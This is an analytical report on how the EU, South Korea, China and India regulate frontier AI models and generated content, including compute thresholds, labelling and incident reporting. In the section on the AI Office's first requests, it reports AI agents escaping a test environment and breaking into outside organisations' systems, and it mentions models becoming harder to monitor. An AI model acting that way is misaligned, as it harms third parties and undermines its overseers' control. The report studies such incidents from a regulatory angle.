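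For a year, the duties applied to model providers but the Commission could not fine them. It can now fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the source code and weights, up to the level of access the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. This prevents the company from learning which tests to prepare for. The American government addressed the same concern by classifying its benchmark.

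A company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

### The first questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its new powers. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

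The hardest questions have concerned AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of OpenAI's agents had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office wrote to the companies after finding their voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

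The word "voluntarily" suggests that the two companies did not consider the break-ins serious incidents under Article 55, because they would have had to report such incidents. The code sets a five-day deadline for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One likely difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's agent escaped during a test. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to have been written for planned trials and fits an accidental escape badly. OpenAI's case for exclusion is much weaker if the model was already on sale in the EU. In September the Commission would not comment on which versions were available there,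 according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The Commission evidently thinks it has enough authority to question both companies. In November it asked them further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

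So far, the Commission has learned about these incidents largely by asking. It is unclear how many models companies have notified the Commission about under Article 52, or how many incident reports they have filed. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but there is no public register of incident reports.

### Objections in Europe

Businesses have complained mostly about uncertainty and timing. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years because the rules were unclear and overlapped. A spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed the delay for high-risk systems. In the amending regulation, the EU's legislators accepted that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

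They did not extend this concession to frontier developers. That seems right, because few companies train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, most of them are rich, and a notification costs almost nothing compared with the training run. The complaint is stronger against Article 50, which applies even to small companies that sell image generators.

Civil-society groups object that the Commission depends too much on what companies tell it. In November 2026, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and researchers including Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarises. They want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

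Compliance with the EU's notification rule is hard to verify. A company that counts its own training compute as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold, files no notification, and outsiders' estimates are often too rough to contradict it. The energy reports that data centres file in the EU don't help much either. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notification, but it has to find out about the model first.

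After the agent incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could now restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. The AI Office needs staff with the right expertise to make use of access to a model's weights. The amending regulation requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but doesn't specify an amount.

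### South Korea's labels

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. ZwillGen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the Act's duties into three groups: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and wider governance for high-impact systems. High-impact systems are those used in sensitive areas such as health care.

A company that offers a generative AI product must tell users in advance that the product uses AI and label its output as AI-generated. The presidential decree that fills in the Act's details allows an invisible, machine-readable mark on ordinary output if the company also informs the user at least once in words or sound. Output that is hard to tell from reality needs a notice that people can clearly recognise, though artistic works can carry a less intrusive one, as in the EU.

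The duty applies only to businesses that develop AI or offer AI products and services. Someone who uses an AI tool to make something else is a user and has no duty under the Act. If the advertising agency in the earlier example were in Seoul instead of Madrid, the company behind the video tool would have to label its output, but the agency would not have to label its coffee advertisement. The Korean approach is easier to supervise because there are far fewer toolmakers than users. But a user can crop out a visible label before publishing, which the EU's separate duty on deployers is meant to address.

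Like Article 50, these rules require companies to inform users. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, does not receive routine reports on what companies have labelled.

### South Korea's safety duties

Article 32 of the Korean Act covers the largest models. The decree applies it to an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- its training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP
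- it uses the most advanced AI technology of its time
- its risks could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Act's main reporting duty for frontier models is to submit the results of this work to the ministry. The Act seems to have no equivalent of the EU's two-week notification, and no deadline for reporting a particular incident.

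The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case its operator has both sets of duties.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels content | Providers and professional deployers | Companies that offer generative AI |
| Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption | At least 10^26 FLOP, with two further conditions |
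| Can officials add smaller models? | Yes, by designation | Not without changing the decree |
| What frontier developers report | Notification of the model; serious incidents | Results of safety measures |
| Maximum fine | For model providers, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

In the EU, a company whose model exceeds the compute threshold is covered unless it persuades the Commission otherwise, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. In South Korea, by contrast, a company above the threshold is covered only if its model also meets the other two conditions. Both conditions require judgement, so a developer can cross 10^26 FLOP, conclude that its model is not dangerous enough to be covered, and report nothing to the ministry.

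When the Act took effect in January 2026, the ministry said that no model in the world yet met the conditions. Epoch AI had estimated that Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP almost a year earlier, so either the ministry did not accept that estimate or it thought that Grok-3 failed one of the other conditions. Models have improved much since then, and the ministry's statement may well be out of date, but it shows that the ministry expected the duty to produce few reports at first.

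Most of the models likely to qualify are American, which makes the rules harder to enforce. A foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it had worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in South Korea. The duty may also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for ignoring an order to stop or correct something, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. The representative, who is within the ministry's jurisdiction, submits the safety results.

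### A year without fines

Under the Act, the ministry can fine a company for failing to tell users in advance that a product uses AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists fines for failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. A company that neglects its safety duties would therefore normally get a corrective order first and a fine only if it disobeyed. The maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer.

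South Korea will impose hardly any fines for at least the first year, until January 2027 at the earliest. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced this grace period in November 2025 with its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. It has also generally put off investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. Companies' duties already apply, and officials offer advice through a help desk.

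Some critics wanted the government to suspend the duties as well. The ministry refused in December 2025 and kept the decree largely as drafted, but promised to enforce it flexibly, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, calls the labelling duty and the compute threshold blunt. It also objects that the Act makes companies report on their procedures when officials should be looking at how well the systems perform. This is fair criticism of the safety reports, which could describe an impressive risk-management process for a model that nobody has tested properly. The cost of these reports to industry is less of a worry because almost no companies have to file them, whereas the labelling duty affects many more,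 including start-ups without lawyers.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* makes the opposite complaint, that the government neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes the ministry's documents, which describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Minbyun, a group of human rights lawyers, objected that the Act protects the "users" of AI, such as hospitals and banks, and does little for the patients and borrowers the systems affect.

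Both complaints can be right, since the labelling duty is broad and the safety duty is very narrow. CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* reports that an official defended the Act two days before it took effect, saying it had passed because the country "needed a foundation to keep the discussion going", not because it was perfect. That is a reasonable defence of starting with low fines. It is less convincing for the safety reports, because a ministry that receives none will have little evidence to draw on when it revises the rules.

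## How China and India put generated content first

China and India mainly regulate AI content that reaches the public. A Chinese company must file its chatbot with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion, regardless of how much computing power was used to build the model. India requires online services to label realistic AI images, audio and video and to remove unlawful posts within hours, but it has no general filing system for AI.

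### What a Chinese company files

China brought in rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, on "deep synthesis" in January 2023 and on generative AI services in August 2023. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to produce or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. All three sets of rules single out services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". A 2018 rule explains that this phrase covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and any other service that lets the public express views or could move people to act together.

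A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public starts with a security assessment. China's cybersecurity standards committee described the tests in a technical document of February 2024, which a national standard has since succeeded. Under the 2024 document, the company rejects a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or harmful. It writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The second group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

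The company also files its algorithm. It provides its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a summary for publication. Since September 2025, companies that file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment must also supply material on how they label their output.

The generative service then needs its own filing. The local internet office examines it before the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, completes it. The 2022 rules let a company file an algorithm up to ten working days after launch, but in practice companies wait for the generative service filing before they open to the public, so it works more like a licence.

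An app that only calls somebody else's filed model goes through a lighter registration with the local office. It must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The CAC publishes running totals of filings and registrations. The latest are in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported the earlier ones in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

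| Date in 2026 | Generative services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations grew by 60 per cent in four months and filings by 26 per cent, so a large part of the growth is in products built on models that officials already know about. Foreign products need filings too. A July notice from 网信北京, *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), lists Apple Intelligence among seven filed on-phone services.

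These requirements do not depend on training compute. A one-billion-parameter chatbot that advises the public on current affairs needs a filing, but a model trained with 10^26 operations does not if the company uses it only for its own research. The 2023 rules exclude work that a company does not offer to the public in China.

The 2023 rules also include a duty a little like incident reporting. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. It must also report users who exploit the service for illegal activities. The typical report in China would concern a forbidden text or picture, rather than the stolen model weights or loss of control that a developer reports in California.

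### Visible and hidden labels

Four Chinese agencies, including the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, issued the labelling measures in March 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports that a CAC official said the measures were meant to promote healthy AI development and orderly labelling, and to protect citizens' rights and the public interest.

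The measures, which AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) reproduces in English, require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. Services that could confuse the public must use one, including voice cloning, face swapping and chatbots that imitate human writing. If users can download the result, the file must carry the explicit label too. Under the accompanying national standard, the height of label text on an image must be at least 5 per cent of the image's shorter side, and an audio label can be a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

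An implicit label sits in the file's metadata, where a viewer would not normally notice it. It records that the content is synthetic, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

The provider's code makes a hidden label useful to officials as well as platforms. An investigator who finds a fake video of a bank run could read the code, go to the company that made the tool and ask who requested the video, citing its item number. The EU's machine-readable marks need only show that content is artificial.

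Users can ask for output without a visible label, for instance to use in a film. The provider may agree if its terms of service make the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The logs stay with the company unless the authorities request them.

Social networks and other platforms have to check what users upload. What they tell viewers depends on what they find.

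| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling materials.

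The measures forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so. Users who publish synthetic content must declare it. The requirement to declare covers someone who runs an open-weight model at home, where no service provider has added a label, but it relies on that person's honesty.

### Chinese rules that start from the technology

These rules put content first, but China has been adding others that focus on security. A non-binding official framework on AI safety, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger monitoring of AI risks without setting a threshold for frontier models.

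Since November 2025, most network operators in China have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to their provincial internet office, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. Seriousness depends on measures such as money lost and the number of people whose data leaked. A theft of model weights could qualify if the losses were large enough, but a model deceiving its developer without disrupting a network probably would not.

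The largest departure from regulating content came on 16 October 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The additions cover models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Comments closed on 15 November. The notice on the commerce ministry's website (商务部, 2026) also imposed an immediate duty on exporters. Until the new list takes effect, they must register before sending any of the listed technologies abroad, including exports already under way.

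Unlike the labelling rules, the registration requirement for exporters is a true reporting duty. An exporter has to register if it sells the technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. On the form, it has to give details of both parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value.

The draft contains the kind of thresholds that the domestic rules lack. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, it would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

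- training compute of at least 10^26 operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capabilities that rank among the top ten in the world.

A model can meet the parameter condition while its training compute is far below the compute threshold. For example, a mixture-of-experts model might have 2 trillion parameters, use 100 billion of them on each token and train on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token, its training compute would be 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is less than a fifth of the compute threshold, but the draft would still restrict the model. 荣 names three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0.

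The draft sets separate thresholds for agents, such as planning a chain of at least 20 subtasks with a 90 per cent success rate, or coordinating 60 agents at once. It would ban exports of some technologies outright, including models trained on what China classes as core data.

Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, is exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the global top ten, is exempt because its developer has published the weights. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that a company that wants to open-source a restricted technology in future would get an automatic licence, under a procedure the commerce ministry describes as essentially "report and export at once". The ministry would therefore learn of the release but would not normally block it.

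Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as exporting it, but serving foreign customers through an app, a website or a programming interface would not.

The ministry's spokesperson's two main reasons were that some of the technologies, such as AI that writes and mutates malicious code, could help attackers get into critical systems, and that China wants to keep AI under human control. The spokesperson said that China also wants to encourage open source and international cooperation, and that the list was not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), however, presents the list as part of the competition with Washington.

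A business dispute probably mattered too. Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it had ended the agreement. 荣 credits the case with pushing the export rules forward, and the duty to register changes of control closely matches the case.

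Even with these rules, "content first" is still a mostly accurate description. A Chinese developer that trains a very large model and keeps it in the country does not have to register anything with the commerce ministry. Officials learn about the model when the company offers it to the Chinese public or sends the technology abroad.

### India's rules on synthetic media

India added its duties on generated content to existing rules for online intermediaries. According to the law firm Freshfields, an intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or sends electronic records for someone else, including social networks, web hosts, search engines and payment sites. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the amendments on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. Khaitan & Co, another law firm, says they are meant to curb deepfakes and misinformation.

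The amendments define synthetically generated information as audio, images or video, created or altered by computer, that appears real and depicts a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for reality. The maker's intent does not matter. The definition excludes text, so a cloned voice of a minister announcing a bank closure would need a label, but a machine-written article with the same false news would not.

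A service that lets people make such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. It may not let anyone remove the label or the metadata. It must also take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making certain unlawful material, such as child sexual abuse images, non-consensual intimate images and forged documents.

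In India, social networks with more than 5 million registered users must also ask users whether a post is synthetic before it goes up, and use technical tools to check the answer. They must label the post if either the user or the check confirms that it is synthetic. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post, which is a much greater threat to a large network than most fines.

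The ministry changed a good deal after its draft of October 2025.

| | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Any information that reasonably appears authentic | Realistic audio, images and video |
| Routine editing | No exemption | Exempt if done in good faith without changing the meaning |
| Visible label | At least 10% of the image | "Prominent", with no minimum size |
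| Audio label | First 10% of the recording | A prominent notice before the recording |
| Time to obey a removal order | No change from 36 hours | Three hours |

The first four changes made the rules easier to follow. Under the draft, a photograph with a brightened sky might have needed a label covering a tenth of its area. The last change made the rules harder to follow, and companies had no chance to comment on it because it was not in the draft.

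Platforms now have three hours to act on a removal order from a court or the government, and two hours, down from 24, to deal with a complaint about intimate images. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* notes that the shorter limits apply to all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it. Platforms must also remind users of the rules every three months, according to SCC Online (2026).

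The amendments require very little reporting to the government. Users declare synthetic content to the platform, and the platform tells viewers. Platforms must report a post to the authorities if it involves a crime that Indian law already requires people to report, such as child sexual abuse. Large platforms publish monthly figures on complaints and removals, but these cover all kinds of content. India's computer emergency team requires reports of cyber incidents within six hours, and its 2022 list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI systems. Under that rule, a developer would have to report a hacked model but not a dangerous ability it found in testing.

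India briefly tried to control models before release. On 1 March 2024 the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later.

### Censorship and three-hour deadlines

China's labelling rules restrict speech less than the filing system around them does. A lawful picture can stay online with a label, but a chatbot must undergo a security assessment that checks whether its answers respect "core socialist values", and a service that fails cannot easily open to the public. A chatbot with millions of users can spread fraud and rumour on a large scale, as the CAC would argue. But the tests treat incitement to violence and criticism of the state as parts of the same problem, which gives companies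 a strong incentive to train their models to avoid both.

Hidden labels raise a narrower concern about anonymity. The file of a satirical video about an official contains a provider code and an item number, and the provider may know the real name of the user who made it. The same information helps the victim of a fake nude find out who made it. Whether the benefit outweighs the danger depends on who can demand the records and for what purpose, and Chinese users have few independent ways to challenge such a demand.

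Critics in India have concentrated on the removal deadlines. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that such short limits leave no time for meaningful human review and push platforms to remove too much automatically. The government can answer that a fake intimate video does most of its harm in the first few hours. That supports the two-hour limit, since a moderator can often recognise such a video at a glance, but it does little to justify applying the three-hour limit to political posts, where the platform may need a lawyer to tell whether an order is valid. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act allows 48 hours and covers only intimate images.

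Indian companies also had only ten days to prepare. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Synthetic Information Related Amendments to Intermediary Guidelines* (2026) calls the timeline "aggressive". In that time, a large platform had to change its upload page, connect it to detection software and retrain its moderators.

Detection is the hardest part to make work in both countries. A platform might receive 10 million uploads a day, of which 500,000 are synthetic but unlabelled. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine posts would flag 450,000 synthetic items and 190,000 genuine ones, so nearly a third of its flags would be wrong. China's "suspected" label allows for this uncertainty. India's rules have no middle category, so a platform has to decide whether its check has confirmed that a post is synthetic.

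### Whether the labels are there

Chinese companies responded to the labelling measures. In a September summary marked "AI generated", Caixin Global (2025) listed DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, SenseTime, Douyin and Xiaohongshu among the firms that had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. Zhipu's chatbot adds a disclaimer to text that a user copies. This is evidence that large firms installed the features, but it doesn't show how many synthetic posts still carry a label after people have cropped, re-recorded and shared them.

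Enforcement figures don't resolve that question either. The CAC said it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal content in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2025. Strict enforcement, common violations or both could explain those numbers. They also predate the labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025.

The best tests of whether labels survive were done on Western platforms. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with provenance metadata to eight social networks. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The publication Indicator ran a larger test that year with 516 posts on several platforms, which correctly labelled about 30 per cent of them.

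Several of those networks operate in India, and both tests took place before the Indian rules required the networks to check, so their performance may have improved since. A regulator could find out cheaply by uploading a few thousand labelled files to each large platform and counting how many labels reached viewers, but neither government appears to have published such a test.

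## Do the thresholds pick out the right developers?

A threshold for developers is harder to test than a labelling rule because nobody has a list of dangerous developers to check it against. But one can look for two kinds of error: developers that officials needed to hear from but missed, and developers that had to report but had little to disclose.

### Why lawmakers count operations

The argument over training compute began in 2024, after the United States and the European Union had chosen their thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended training compute as a first filter. Officials would use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, then use other tools, such as tests of what a model can do, to decide what to do next.

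The main attraction of a compute threshold is that developers know roughly how much compute they will use in total well before they have a finished model to test.

Compute also tracks cost. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^23 operations would cost about $140,000. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small start-ups without a special exemption for them.

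A company can't easily hide 70 million chip-hours, because they appear on somebody's bill. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates cloud companies' billing records as a monitoring tool that governments could use now, although the records don't cover a developer's private machines. But Ansari also found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. Compute figures are hard to game if somebody checks them against the bills, but no government seems to do this routinely yet.

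Epoch AI has indirect evidence that compute tracks ability. When a developer reveals nothing about its training, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. To check the method, it hid the known figures for several models and tried to recover them from the scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small next to the thousandfold gap between 10^23 and 10^26, so the link between compute and ability is real, but it is too large to show reliably whether a particular model used 7 × 10^25 operations or 1.2 × 10^26. Epoch AI also calibrated the method only on models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and did not use it on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

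### Who was above the lines

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the EU's threshold. It had searched recent releases by companies with enough hardware, the top scorers on common benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It classed only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. It could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded the threshold.

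The 33 models came from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco and Inflection, a start-up whose listed models only just reached the threshold. Few people would have considered either company to be at the frontier by then. The EU's threshold therefore covered the leading developers and several that were some way behind them.

The American threshold of 10^26 had the opposite problem. Only two models on the list had estimates above it: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a speculative estimate. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was at 6.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI gave no figure for some of OpenAI's and Google's strongest models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those were also below the threshold, a law based only on released models would have missed two of the leading developers. A duty that covered planned training might still have applied to them.

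Two forecasts from spring 2025 suggest that the thresholds will not miss the leading developers for long. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates from models released between 2017 and 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that run as it has been since 2010, and counts how many models exceed a given threshold.

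| Forecast | Line | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The ranges in the first two rows are 90 per cent confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's low and high figures come from separate scenarios, one in which investment levels off and one in which it booms. Steady growth between Epoch AI's two middle figures would give about 118 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, within the other forecast's range.

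Both forecasts count models rather than the companies that would have to report. Epoch AI includes only "notable" models, which are state of the art, widely used, highly cited or otherwise important, and it counts a base model and its later refinements as one. A law might count each version separately. But one developer can account for many models. An agency could easily read 235 short notifications a year, but it would struggle to evaluate 235 models.

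The forecasts are difficult to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes, parameter counts or training times for several of their largest systems, which makes every outside count less reliable.

### Where compute and danger come apart

As early as 2024, *Data-Centric AI Governance* called the American threshold arbitrary and pointed to new training methods that get similar results with much less computing power. It concluded that a threshold based on the number of operations might not pick out the models people worry about.

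Later estimates support the point about efficiency, but they vary widely. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of between three and 60 each year. A level of ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slow rate, or in less than seven months at the fast rate. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that dangerous training would eventually fit on clusters too small for anybody to monitor.

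Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari describes, instead recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, because training runs have grown so fast that a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models.

These proposals seem to contradict each other because they assume different purposes for the threshold. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models of the day has to rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to cover any model that could help somebody make a pathogen has to fall as such models get cheaper to train. The EU's class serves the first purpose, since the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones rather than with a fixed level of ability. The FRONTIER Act serves the second, since it targets a fixed kind of harm, and this makes its rule that the threshold can only go up harder to defend.

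The frontier moves so quickly that experts can misjudge it. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still described 10^26 as above the frontier, even though xAI had released Grok-3 the month before. The same paper mentions "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations a developer used for the efficiency of its algorithms. If algorithms had become nine times more efficient since some base year, a run of 2 × 10^25 would count as 1.8 × 10^26. This adjustment is right in principle, but when estimates of yearly progress differ by a factor of 20, a company and a regulator could both calculate in good faith and disagree about whether the law applies.

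#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose the teacher is the trillion-parameter chatbot from the first section, which took 10^26 operations to train. It generates a trillion tokens of private training text, using about 2 × 10^24 operations. A student with 50 billion parameters then trains on ten trillion tokens, including those, using another 3 × 10^24 operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the student's developer counts the operations used to generate the text and train the student, but not those used to train the teacher. The total is 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold, even though the student has inherited some of the teacher's abilities.

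If every student model's compute total included its teacher's, a tiny model that sorts emails could count as a frontier model. But leaving the teacher out means that a capable student can go unreported unless the Commission learns about it some other way.

#### Reasoning at run time

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work for longer, or by running it many times and picking the best attempt. Both methods use computing power after training is over. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's Act, Biden's order and Britain's emerging code all leave this run-time computing out of their thresholds. Ansari suggests that a model that reasons at length might need only 10^24 operations of training to gain an ability that would take 10^26 in a model that answers at once. These figures are an illustration, not a measurement, so the factor of 100 is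 not a sound basis for a rule.

There is better evidence that reasoning matters a good deal. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models that don't reason. Some of that difference comes from extra training, which thresholds do count. Still, if two companies had identical copies of a model, the one with more chips to run it on could do things the other couldn't.

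Ansari adds that developers can turn a modest model into a powerful agent by giving it tools and memory, and that change would not show up in a count of training operations.

#### Narrow models

A model can be dangerous in one field without being large. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none, so every publicly known biology model fell below the general thresholds in both the EU and the United States. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold for biology models, but it lapsed with the order.

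Epoch AI found no image generators above 10^25 operations either. Stable Diffusion 3 used less than 10^23, and some top-ranked image models came from companies that probably couldn't have afforded 10^25. Video models take more computing power, and Epoch AI thought that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 had probably exceeded 10^25. Faking a photograph or a voice doesn't require a frontier model, so a threshold designed for frontier models won't cover the company that supplied the tool.

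Most people in this debate now roughly agree that compute is useful as a first filter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* describes it as most useful as an initial metric, and Ansari calls it a useful pre-screen that is not sufficient on its own. Heim and Koessler proposed something similar in 2024, and the evidence since then has mostly shown how coarse the filter is.

### Money, tests, users and content

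| Measure | Who can measure it | When | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer; its cloud company, in part | Before and during training | Misses efficient, distilled and narrow models |
| Spending and revenue | The company's accountants and auditors | After the money has moved | Says nothing about any particular model |
| Tested capability | Anyone with access to the model and good tests | Once there is a working model | Lacks agreed tests; needs a list of models to test |
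| Number of users | The operator of the service | After release | Misses internal use and downloaded models |
| Type of content | The toolmaker, platform or viewer | When somebody makes or posts it | Gives no warning; detectors make mistakes |

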